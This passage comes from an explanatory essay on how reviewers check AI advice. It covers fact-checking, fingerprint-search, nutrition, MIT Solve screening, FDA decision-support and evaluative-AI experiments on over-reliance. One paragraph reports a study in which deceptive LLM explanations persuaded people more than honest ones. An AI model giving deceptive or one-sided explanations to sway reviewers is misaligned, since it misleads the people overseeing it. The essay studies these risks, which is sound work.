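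People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time, those who saw the paragraphs 73%, and those who saw the explanation 74%. The two kinds of help were about equally good overall, but people took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. Accuracy differs between the two when the claims are sorted by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right. The correlations in the last column again come from applying the formula to the published figures.

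| What people saw besides the claim | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Error correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.10 |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.23 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 0.50 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.44 |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% | 0.15 |

With only 16 people in each group, each row is based on about 70 judgments of claims the AI got wrong, so the individual numbers are imprecise. Still, the order is the same as in the Google DeepMind study. Sources raise the correlation somewhat, and an explanation with a verdict raises it far more.

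The fourth row suggests a risk in showing sources and a verdict together. People shown both spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, and most said they had based their judgments on the paragraphs. But when the AI was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people shown only the paragraphs. If that difference is real, reading the sources did not fully protect them from a mistaken summary of those sources.

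Si and colleagues found that people who read the retrieved paragraphs were more confident in their judgments, both right and wrong, than people who read only explanations. A reviewer who has read ten of them may feel entitled to a firm opinion even if the paragraphs lacked the crucial sentence.

Whether people read the sources an AI finds depends partly on the layout. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people saw an AI's verdict on a claim and could open two source documents on the same screen. Sixty-four per cent opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, only 10 to 28% of people clicked on them. Written explanations made people less likely to open the documents. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57% of those with one.

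The task also affects whether reviewers check the sources themselves. The researchers first asked pilot participants whether each claim was true or false, and found that they often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. To get participants to consider its verdict, the researchers added a time limit and asked instead whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. The original question is probably better for a designer who wants an independent check.

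### The AI still chooses what to quote

The AI still influences the reviewer when its verdict is hidden, because it chooses what the reviewer reads. Suppose it finds ten snippets about a claim, four in favour and six against, and each one doubles the odds in the direction it supports. Starting from even odds, a person who read all ten would put the chance that the claim is true at 20%. If the AI shows only three of the favourable snippets, a reader who takes them for a fair sample arrives at odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. The reader reaches the wrong conclusion even though every quotation is genuine and they have reasoned correctly from what they were shown.

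In the Google DeepMind study, the choice of quotations was closely tied to the AI's verdict. Of the AI's 50 runs on each sentence, Jain and colleagues considered only those that agreed with the majority verdict. They displayed the one that scored highest with a second model, which they had trained on people's preferences between fact-checks. The format rules for the AI's training examples also required the explanation to cite every selected quotation. Raters who saw only the quotations were therefore seeing the evidence for an argument that the researchers had removed, and an attentive rater could often have guessed the verdict.

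As a safeguard, designers can also display the search results so that reviewers can see what the AI passed over. The raters with quotations had these results too. But few people will compare every snippet with the selection, and the group that had only the unselected results gained almost nothing from them. That comparison is uncertain because the two groups did not differ significantly. If it holds, the AI's selection is both what makes the design useful and the source of its remaining influence on reviewers. Designers then cannot remove that influence by hiding more of the output without also losing the usefulness.

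None of the ten groups saw quotations from two opposing runs without the arguments and verdicts. Such a group would have shown whether the benefit remains when the quotations are less one-sided. The debate group is a poor substitute because it had to read both arguments in full.

Evidence the AI fails to find can do as much damage as evidence it leaves out. Si and colleagues found that for 18.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked at least one sentence needed to judge the claim. The AI's verdict was right 67.6% of the time on those claims, compared with 80.4% on the others. People's accuracy also fell in every group that had help, sometimes by a wide margin. A gap in the search results thus tends to mislead the AI and the reviewer on the same case, unless the reviewer also runs their own search.

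Some kinds of quotation also persuade more than they should. *Show me the evidence* deliberately hid the names of sources from participants, who complained and tried to judge which documents were reliable from their format, language and, most often, whether they contained statistics. One said that "actual numbers and data from respectable sources" usually persuaded them to agree with the AI, though nothing on the screen showed whether a source was respectable. An AI that tends to quote figures could sway such readers without giving any verdict. Showing the source's name at least gives them a better basis for judging reliability.

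### Fingerprint candidates in a different order

Fingerprint examiners have worked for decades with computers that select evidence without giving a verdict. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) compares a mark from a crime scene with millions of stored prints and returns a list of the most similar ones, often 10 or 20. The examiner compares each candidate with the mark and decides whether they came from the same finger. The examiner still gets hints about which candidate is likely to match, because the system ranks them and usually gives each one a score.

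Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, measured how much those hints influenced 23 qualified examiners who believed they were doing ordinary casework. For each of 160 marks of medium or low quality, the researchers prepared five lists. One had no matching print, as is usual in real searches. The other four had the match in first place, just below first, well down the list, or last. Different examiners received different versions, so the same pair of prints appeared in different positions. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons in all.

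The examiners missed the matching print 26.2% of the time when it was at the top, 28.3% and 31.3% at the positions in between, and 26.3% at the bottom. These differences were not significant. But the examiners spent longer on the matching print when it was at the top than when the same print was further down. Misses were more common in quick comparisons, and in the researchers' statistical model, position also had its largest effect when the comparison was quick. An examiner who took time over every candidate was hardly affected by the ranking. The examiners chose their own pace, however, so the experiment does not prove that hurrying caused the misses.

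The examiners also declared 49 false matches, mostly with candidates in the first two positions. Thirty-seven may have been clerical errors, since the examiner had marked more than one print on the same list as a match, but the other 12 were also concentrated at the top. In some cases the true match was further down the same list. Dror and Wertheim take this as proof that position misled the examiners. It is weaker evidence than the timing result because the researchers describe moving only the matching print, so the wrong candidates at the top were probably also the ones that looked most like the mark.

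The scores had a smaller and less consistent effect than the ranking. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 members of the public compared a photograph of a robber with three similar faces, which had been randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale of similarity, they rated the face with the top score 4.2 on average and the others 3.6 and 3.2. These ratings do not necessarily contradict the smaller effect of scores, because the face with the score of 98 always came first on the page, and participants may have been responding to its position as much as to its score.

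If the ranking misleads examiners, the system could present the candidates in random order. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) reports that the Dutch national police are considering this, along with removing the scores. Their examiners already analyse the mark before they see any candidates, and the list doesn't include names. Gibb and Riemen worry that if 95% of matches are ranked first, examiners will pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them.

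The same 95% is also a reason to keep the ranking, since a busy examiner can use it to decide where to look. In a second experiment by Dror and Wertheim, examiners missed the matching print more often when the list was in random order. But the reordering had also left matching prints with much lower scores on average, so either change could have caused the extra misses. A third experiment found no difference in misses between random and original order. The researchers concluded that random order would be easy to introduce, but that nobody had yet shown it to be an improvement.

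Random order would not change which sources the AI selects. Suppose one fingerprint in a million resembles a given mark closely enough to fool an examiner. A suspect the police found by other means would almost never have such a print by chance, but a search of 10 million prints would turn up about ten. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to an American, Brandon Mayfield, after a database search produced a remarkably similar print. Dror and Wertheim argue that examiners may need to demand a closer resemblance when a candidate comes from a large database, and they found no laboratory guidelines that said so. A fact-checker has the same reason to be cautious about a quotation that fits a claim perfectly if an AI searched the whole web to find it.

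## Separating the answer from the reasons

In the Google DeepMind study, fact-checkers saw the quotations without the AI's argument or verdict. A designer can also show the explanation without the recommendation, or the recommendation without the explanation. Experiments only partly support the expectation that hiding the recommendation is safe, because the reviewer still has to reach an answer, and that hiding the explanation is reckless, because the reviewer can't see what the AI's answer is based on.

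### The explanation without the answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people pictures and descriptions of two meals and asked which had more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up in three of the 24 questions. The first of the three measured what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third measured what they had learned.

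A simulated AI called the Meal Assistant provided the help. In the first experiment, people saw its recommendation and a one-sentence explanation before choosing a meal. In the second, they chose a meal, then saw both, and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the explanation, for example "Avocados are a significant source of fat", and had to work out which meal to pick. For other facts, the same people had no help and found out only whether their answer was right.

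Gajos and Mamykina scored improvement as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who went from 50% to 75% right scored 0.5, and someone who got worse had a negative score. The table gives the averages, with the scores for the unassisted facts in brackets.

| What people saw | People | Improvement with help on screen | Improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation, before choosing | 251 | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
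| Recommendation and explanation, after a first choice | 268 | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three designs improved people's answers while the help was on screen. Only the explanation without a recommendation also led to significantly more learning than no help. A correction followed by the same explanation scored 0.32, which was about the same amount of learning. A replication with new participants, whose number the paper gives as both 270 and 300, had the same result.

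The experiments compared each design with no help but never compared the designs with each other. Participants were also mostly unpaid volunteers in the first two experiments and mostly paid workers in the third. But the replication used only volunteers, so this difference is unlikely to be why people learned from the explanation alone.

Gajos and Mamykina think the difference comes from how much work the reader has to do. A person who sees a recommendation can follow it and skip the explanation. Without the recommendation, the explanation helps only people who work out the answer themselves, by noticing which meal contains avocado and deciding whether anything in the other meal outweighs it. The idea came partly from research on navigation. In one study, people whose map showed their location found their way equally well with or without arrows showing where to turn, but learned more without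 them.

The same reasoning could explain why people learned nothing extra when they chose first. Once the recommendation appeared, they could simply accept or reject it. The weakness of the explanation-only design is that it depends on the reader being willing to think. In the combined data from the third experiment and its replication, people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work had a learning score of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

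Learning is a sign that people engaged with the explanation, but it does not measure their independence. A reviewer who has learned more will catch some errors that a beginner would miss. But if the AI is wrong about avocados, a reviewer who learned about them from the AI will repeat its mistake later, even without its help. Something similar may have happened to the medical trainees whose errors became more alike after they practised with an AI's output.

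### When the explanation gives the answer away

Hiding a recommendation protects the reviewer only if the explanation doesn't reveal it. In the nutrition task, the explanation often did. When the question is about fat and only one meal contains avocado, the sentence about avocados points to that meal. This would explain why people did so well without the recommendation.

That is harmless when the AI is right. The Meal Assistant was always right, although participants were told it could be wrong, so the experiments gave people no bad advice to resist. Gajos and Mamykina list this as a limitation and leave open whether the design reduces over-reliance.

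The Google DeepMind study did include wrong explanations, and hiding the verdict may not have protected raters from them. The strawberry example suggests why. Its explanation concludes that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, so the verdict "Accurate" adds nothing. Deleting that conclusion wouldn't help much, because raters could easily draw it from the two amounts the explanation compares.

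Other explanations have the opposite problem and make no sense without the answer. Suppose an AI predicts whether a patient will return to hospital and explains its prediction by listing how much each feature contributed. If the screen shows only that age mattered most and blood pressure came second, a doctor can't tell whether they raised or lowered the risk. If it shows the signed contributions, say +0.8 for age, +0.5 for blood pressure and −0.4 for not smoking, the doctor can add them up. The total is +0.9 in log-odds, or a 71% chance of return if the starting odds are even, so the doctor now has both the AI's prediction and its confidence.

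When an AI highlights a patch on a scan without labeling it, a radiologist knows where the AI found something relevant but not whether it counts for or against cancer. Adding that label brings the highlight close to a diagnosis.

The design probably works best when the explanation supplies one fact and the decision needs several. A warning that a certain drug strains the kidneys helps a doctor choose among five treatments without settling the choice. The design probably works less well in yes-or-no tasks, where almost any reason favors one answer.

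### Explaining a likely mistake

An explanation can also leave out whatever the reader probably knows already. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 people who had to choose suitable exercise for someone. The AI's recommendation stayed on the screen, and the researchers varied the reasons that came with it.

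Most explanations list everything in favour of the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for preferring that choice to a particular alternative. Suppose the AI recommends swimming to a person with bad knees who wants to get fit, and most people would have said running. An ordinary explanation might be that swimming burns energy, strengthens the heart and is easy on the joints. The contrastive explanation would include only the joints, because running also has the other two benefits.

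Producing such explanations requires knowing which alternative the reader has in mind. Buçinca and colleagues trained one model to make the recommendation and another to predict what an average person would choose. A third component identified how the two choices differed, and a language model put those differences into words, leaving out everything the choices had in common.

People who saw these explanations improved their skill at the task significantly more than people who saw the ordinary kind, and their decisions with the AI's help were just as accurate. Comparing the AI's choice with a random alternative seemed to teach people less than comparing it with the predicted one, but the difference was only marginally significant. Another group entered an answer first, then saw it compared with the AI's. They learned about as much and were about as accurate, but felt less competent and less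 in control. The study measured only short-term learning.

These results complicate the explanation Gajos and Mamykina gave for their own. If a visible recommendation always led people to skip the reasons, changing the reasons would have made no difference. Some people evidently read the reasons, at least when these are short and address something the reader had wrong.

Contrastive explanations carry two risks for a reviewer who is supposed to catch the AI's errors, and ordinary explanations carry them less or not at all. First, when the AI is wrong and the reviewer's initial thought was right, the explanation gives reasons directly against the right answer. Second, when the AI and the average person share a mistaken belief, the explanation omits it because it covers only their differences. For example, if both wrongly assume that someone can swim, the explanation won't mention that assumption.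 Contrastive explanations may therefore be a poor way to expose shared errors, even if they are good for teaching.

### The answer without the explanation

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs competitions for start-ups with a social purpose. Its staff screen thousands of applications a year and reject about half before outside judges see them. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI's reasons improve this screening, using 48 applications to a 2024 competition on access to health care.

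The 228 screeners were 72 people who worked for MIT Solve or judged its competitions, and 156 students and recent graduates. They decided whether each application should go forward, and failing any of five criteria was enough for rejection. Three criteria were factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage. The other two required judgment, such as whether the application was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

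GPT-4 assessed the same 48 applications and recommended passing 20 of them. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no advice, a bare recommendation on each criterion, and a recommendation with a written rationale of about 200 words. Screeners could always read the full application and an AI-written summary of it, so even those without advice may have been influenced by an AI.

The table shows how often screeners made the decision that the AI recommended, calculated from the study's regression results.

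| The AI's recommendation | No advice | Bare recommendation | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The rationale made a difference only when the AI rejected an application on a matter of judgment. In those cases it raised agreement with the AI by a further 12 percentage points, and experts were as susceptible as students. A fluent rationale can sway a screener on whether an application deserves a judge's time because that is harder to check than whether a prototype exists.

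Greater agreement with the AI would be welcome if its judgment were better than the screeners', so Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with ratings by outside judges. Screeners who saw bare recommendations picked better applications than unaided screeners or those who also saw rationales. The later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both kinds of advice beat unaided screening, with no extra benefit from the rationales. The newest version, as quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), again finds that only bare recommendations improved decisions. The versions differ on whether advice with a rationale is better than no advice, but in all of them rationales made screeners more compliant without making their choices better than bare recommendations did.

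The rationales seem to have done the most damage where the AI was wrong. In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reported that when the AI rejected applications that experts rated highly, screeners who saw only its recommendation overrode it 80% of the time, while those who also saw a rationale did so only 40% of the time. GPT-4 rejected just 28 applications in all, so these percentages probably rest on a handful of good ones. Still, the drop is far larger than the rationales' average effect, and these are the cases for which MIT Solve would want a human screener.

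Lane and colleagues suggest that when the AI rejects an application without giving a rationale, people try to find out what is wrong with it, whereas a rationale removes the need to look. Their mouse-click data are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because people who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to justify themselves.

The time limit may also have mattered. Screeners had a 2.5-minute countdown for each application, and most people can't read five 200-word rationales in that time. With an hour, screeners might have used the rationales to find mistakes. But plenty of real screening is also rushed, and the result is a reason for caution there.

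Showing only the recommendation did not keep the screeners independent either. Their overall agreement with the AI was 54% without advice, 73% with the recommendation alone and 75% with a rationale added. Corrected for chance, these are kappas of about 0.13, 0.48 and 0.51. Nearly all of the increase came from seeing the recommendation. Hiding the rationale seems to have kept the screeners willing to overrule some bad rejections, which is valuable, but an organisation that wants a separate opinion would have to hide the recommendation too.

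### Do visible reasons protect judgment?

Bad reasons from a language model often look no worse than good ones, which undermines the usual case for explanations, that a reviewer who can see the AI's reasons will notice when they are bad. In an experiment with 589 people, *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found deceptive AI explanations more persuasive than honest ones. *Evaluating the False Trust* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested both reasoning traces (the step-by-step text a model produces on the way to an answer) and explanations written after the answer. Both made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

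Some evidence is more favorable to explanations. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and members of the public assessed images with an AI's help. Explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than the AI's prediction alone, but the physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This is useful because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague.

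American law nonetheless gives visible reasons a central role. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, lists the conditions. The fourth is that the software's purpose must include letting the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, so an AI that reads X-rays can't qualify even if it provides clear reasons for its output.

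The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated January 29, 2026, replaced one issued on January 6, which had replaced the 2022 guidance. According to the CITI Program, a training provider, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the software's intended patients, the inputs it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and its known limitations. The output should also show which facts about the patient the software used and any data that were missing or unusual.

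The GPT-4 rationale that misled the screeners at MIT Solve was an argument for one decision on one application. Most of the FDA's list instead describes the software itself, and would help a doctor judge when to distrust it. For example, if the developers tested the software only on people under 70, a doctor with an 85-year-old patient has a reason for doubt that no argument about that patient would provide.

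The FDA also recognises that reviewers need time. The CITI Program reports that software for urgent decisions generally fails the fourth condition, because clinicians can't examine its basis quickly enough. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA's 2026 revision removed a discussion of time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. That discussion concerned a different condition, on whether the software merely supports a professional's decision. According to the National Law Review, the FDA now considers time pressure and the level of automation when it applies the fourth condition.

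JD Supra also notes new examples of software that meets the other conditions but offers a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. The statute does not exempt such software, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. A clinician may thus see one answer and the reasons for it, much as the MIT Solve screeners did. Software can pass the independent-review test even if clinicians rarely review its basis, or review it and are persuaded when they shouldn't be. "Independently" in the statute means that clinicians can examine the basis for themselves, which does not ensure that their errors are independent of the software's.

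### What reasons are still needed for

Even if explanations don't improve decisions, accountability is one good reason to keep them. A start-up that MIT Solve turns down can reasonably ask why, and a recommendation alone gives the screener no explanation to pass on.

An AI's rationale is a doubtful substitute for the screener's own reasons. Lane and colleagues stress that GPT-4's rationales are plausible text, not a record of how it reached its recommendation, and that GPT-4 can assess the same application differently on another run. When a screener rejects an application, what counts is why the screener was persuaded. Copying GPT-4's rationale into the file would make the decision look better founded than it was.

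People may also prefer not to know the reasons. The economist Alex Chan had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of default. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) reports that participants avoided looking at the AI's reasons when doing so caused moral discomfort. An optional explanation may therefore go unread in the cases where someone most needs to answer for the decision.

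The other reason to keep explanations is that they make some errors obvious. If an AI rejects an application for lacking a prototype, and the application includes a photograph of one, a screener who knows the reason for the rejection can spot the mistake in seconds. A screener who saw only "fail" would have to check all five criteria. The mouse-click records offer some support for this, since among screeners who saw rationales, those who clicked more were more likely to overrule the AI's rejections on factual criteria.

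However, an explanation that seems flawed does not always mean that the answer is wrong. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the University of Texas' McCombs School of Business, describes research in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of features relevant to the task. They reasonably suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. A reviewer cannot tell whether a recommendation is wrong just from knowing that gender influenced it. That influence may still be a good reason to investigate the system, but this should be done by someone with access to many of its decisions.

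Accountability and investigation require that someone can read the AI's reasons, but not that the reviewer reads them before deciding. An organisation could store every explanation for auditors and appeals while its reviewers work without them. Several MIT Solve screeners made a milder request, to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, though Lane and colleagues warn that this could take more time and effort.

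They also suggest matching the explanation to the criterion. For factual criteria, the AI would point to the relevant passage of the application, which a screener can check. For matters of judgment, it would offer several tentative views instead of one confident argument. The experiment tested neither format, but the suggestion is consistent with its main result, since the rationales increased compliance only where screeners had no simple fact to check.

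## Evidence for and against each possible answer

An AI can list the evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the reviewer, which Miller calls evaluative AI. At MIT Solve, by contrast, the AI's reasons for failing an application did not tell screeners why it might deserve to pass. Miller's 2023 paper proposes evaluative AI but does not test it, and later experiments have had mixed results on whether it helps.

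### Miller's case against recommendations

Miller describes two imaginary friends with good judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then gives reasons, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you reasons for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Yet most software that advises people works like Bluster, a pattern sometimes called "recommend and defend".

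Miller's main complaint is that explaining an AI's recommendation doesn't help a reviewer who disagrees with it to test their own view. Suppose a dermatologist suspects melanoma and the AI recommends basal cell carcinoma, a less dangerous skin cancer. A conventional explanation lists the evidence for basal cell carcinoma. A more elaborate one might add why the AI rejected melanoma. Neither lists the evidence for melanoma, which the dermatologist needs to test her suspicion.

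Miller also thinks that recommendations come at the wrong point in the process. Experts usually start with a few options drawn from experience, then check each one against the facts. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI is meant to help with that search. Miller doesn't think delaying the recommendation is enough, because the system would still be recommending an answer, as Bluster does.

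His example is a prototype screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The system highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as plausible: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun-damaged skin). The doctor selects one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour. It lists the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then examine another diagnosis in the same way. The screen never shows which of the three is the most likely.

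The highlighting still conveys part of the AI's opinion. If the AI wrongly rules out the correct diagnosis, a doctor who examines only the highlighted diagnoses will miss it too. Miller suggests highlighting every option whose probability is close enough to that of the most likely one. Fewer options would then be highlighted as the AI became more confident, and highlighting only one would amount to recommending it.

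Miller intends this for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that they will probably like the extra work less than being given an answer.

### How much each fact counts

A system that lists evidence for and against an option needs some way to decide which facts go on which side and how much they matter. Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, proposed a measure that the statistician I. J. Good had studied decades earlier. For a hypothesis h and an observed fact x, the weight of evidence is

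woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

The top of the fraction is how often the fact occurs when the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither.

Suppose that 60% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 20% of other lesions. Bleeding then has a weight of ln(0.6/0.2), or +1.10. Suppose also that 30% of basal cell carcinomas are asymmetric, compared with 50% of other lesions. Asymmetry then has a weight of ln(0.3/0.5), or −0.51. For a lesion with both features, the weights add up to +0.59, so the odds of basal cell carcinoma are 1.8 times what they were before.

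A positive total raises the probability of the diagnosis but doesn't necessarily make it likely. If the odds were 1 to 4 before the doctor considered these two features, they are now 1.8 to 4, a probability of only 31%. With even starting odds, it would be 64%. A doctor who concludes from the positive total alone that the lesion is probably a basal cell carcinoma is ignoring how uncommon the diagnosis was to begin with. But because the weights leave out the starting odds, doctors can use the rate in their own clinic, which may differ from the rate in the AI's training data.

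People need some preparation to read such numbers. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), which developed the method further, gave participants a tutorial on log-odds and weight of evidence before testing how well they could use the method. It also sorted the weights into seven grades, from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour", so that users wouldn't have to interpret the raw figures.

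Adding up the weights also assumes that, once you know whether the lesion is a basal cell carcinoma, one feature tells you nothing more about another. Suppose the system also considers scabs, and a lesion has a scab exactly when it bleeds. The scab adds no information, but it contributes another +1.10. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, bleeding should raise the probability from 20% to 43%, but adding the scab's weight as well raises it to 69%. The radiologists made the same double-counting mistake with the AI's probability, but here the mistake is built into the display, so a reviewer who adds the weights correctly will repeat it.

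Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose a different basis, computational argumentation, in which claims can support or attack each other. The observation that the scab comes from the bleeding could then be an argument against counting the scab separately. The paper sets out a research agenda, and they have not yet tested the approach on people.

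### Working out the recommendation from the weights

A reviewer can often work out what an evaluative AI would have recommended by adding up the bars on the screen for each option. By Bayes' rule, an option's total weight is the log-odds that the AI gives it after considering the evidence, minus its log-odds beforehand. If every option starts with the same odds, the option with the largest total is therefore the one the AI considers most probable.

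Adding up the weights feature by feature is exact when there are two options and the features are independent. With three or more options, it is an approximation and can favour an option that isn't the most probable. Still, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) says a system can choose its prediction by picking the option with the largest total when all options start with equal odds.

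The largest total can be misleading if the starting odds are unequal. In the skin example, the evidence favours basal cell carcinoma by 0.59, but the AI would put its probability at 31% and recommend against it. A reviewer who mistook the largest total for the AI's recommendation would choose basal cell carcinoma, believing that the AI had recommended it.

Le and colleagues also describe how a reviewer might reasonably depart from the total. The reviewer multiplies each weight by a factor for how much that feature should matter. For example, an AI may have learned to associate dense hair around a lesion with a certain diagnosis. A dermatologist who knows that hair is irrelevant can set its factor to zero and keep the rest. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation can't make this correction, because they can't tell how much of the recommendation depends on the hair.

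The same researchers built a working version of Miller's skin-cancer screen, which they describe in *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024). A user uploads a magnified photograph of a lesion, selects one of seven diagnoses and sees which features of the image count for or against it. Each feature comes with five examples from other patients' photographs to show what it refers to. In one version, the features have medical names, such as "regular pigmentation". In the other, the AI finds its own features and labels them only with numbers, so the user has to work out from the examples what "Feature 3" is.

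Supplying the evidence need not weaken the model. On 140 test images, the versions that supply weights scored about as well as the ordinary image classifiers they were built on. But the researchers did not test whether the screen helps doctors. They also trained the system on 1,000 images of each of the seven diagnoses, although some are much rarer than others in practice. Its totals therefore treat all seven as equally common, and a doctor would have to correct for that.

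### The house-price experiment

The first test with people was in *Towards the New XAI*. Le and colleagues asked 302 members of the public to judge whether 12 houses from a dataset of sales in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age and the quality of its construction, and divided 100 points among the three price ranges according to how likely they thought each was. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about six of the 12.

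One group saw the AI's recommendation and the weight of each fact for or against it. A second group saw the same weights but not the recommendation, so they knew, for example, that the house's age supported the AI's answer without knowing what that answer was. The third group also saw no recommendation but could look up the weights for all three price ranges.

| What participants saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Brier score | Error correlation (r) |
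|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 | 0.56 |
| Evidence for the hidden recommendation | 54.2% | 41.2% | 0.295 | 0.13 |
| Evidence for every price range | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 | 0.30 |

Two of the groups never saw the AI's choice, so for them over-reliance and under-reliance measure only whether their answers matched it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability participants assigned to their answer being right and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

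The study doesn't report the correlations, which come from the same formula as in earlier sections. They depend on how the paper defines over-reliance, which is unclear. Its text counts only answers that match the AI's wrong answer, but its formula for over-reliance counts any wrong answer given when the AI was wrong. If that formula is correct, the three groups were right on 54%, 52% and 61% of the houses. If the text is correct, accuracy was somewhat lower and the correlations somewhat higher.

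Showing evidence for every price range gave the best Brier score, and the difference from both other groups was statistically significant. The improvement was modest, though. Every group's average was worse than 0.25, the score someone would get by giving every answer a probability of 50%. This is partly because the researchers had picked so many houses that the AI got wrong, including three on which it was confident.

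The comparison between the second and third groups is more informative about independence. By the study's formula, both caught about 46 or 47 of every 100 AI errors. But the group that saw evidence for every price range rejected only 24 of every 100 right answers, while the group that saw evidence for one unnamed range rejected 41. The group that saw evidence for every range was the better check, even though its errors were more correlated with the AI's. The fact-checkers who saw quotations without a verdict showed the same pattern.

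Le and colleagues had no group without AI, so nobody knows how well people would have done with the six facts alone. The second group may be a rough substitute, because it seems to have made little use of the AI's evidence. In a follow-up, 95 new participants explained each answer in writing, and those in the second group's condition often ignored the weights and reasoned from the facts about the house. They couldn't easily tell what the weights were for. The sentence about avocados in the nutrition experiments made sense without the recommendation, so it didn't have this problem.

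In the same follow-up, participants who saw evidence for every price range mentioned that evidence more than the other groups did on ten of the 12 houses. For one house, the evidence for "low" and "medium" was about equally strong, and some participants noticed this, writing that either could be right and explaining why they chose the one they did. A single recommendation would not have shown them how close the decision was.

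Another house had a high price, but all six facts counted in favour of "medium", and some counted strongly against "high". Le and colleagues report that all participants chose "medium". Showing both sides protects people from a one-sided argument only when there is evidence on the other side to show. Here the AI had misjudged the evidence, so comparing all three options carefully would have made participants surer of the wrong one.

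### An experiment with a control group

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included the group that Le and colleagues had left out. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each stranger, including age, education, working hours and whether they ate meat. They received £3 and could earn up to £6 more for accurate estimates, because Miller had proposed his design for decisions with something at stake.

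The AI was a simple statistical model whose output Kornowicz split into evidence for and against a high income. In a pretest, people struggled to understand bar charts like those in the house-price study, so he added a written description of the evidence. Participants in the evaluative AI group had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

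| What participants saw | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate | Facts named afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 | 3.08 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 | 2.01 |
| All the evidence | 64 | 0.185 | 56 | 1.69 |
| Recommendation and all the evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 | 1.89 |
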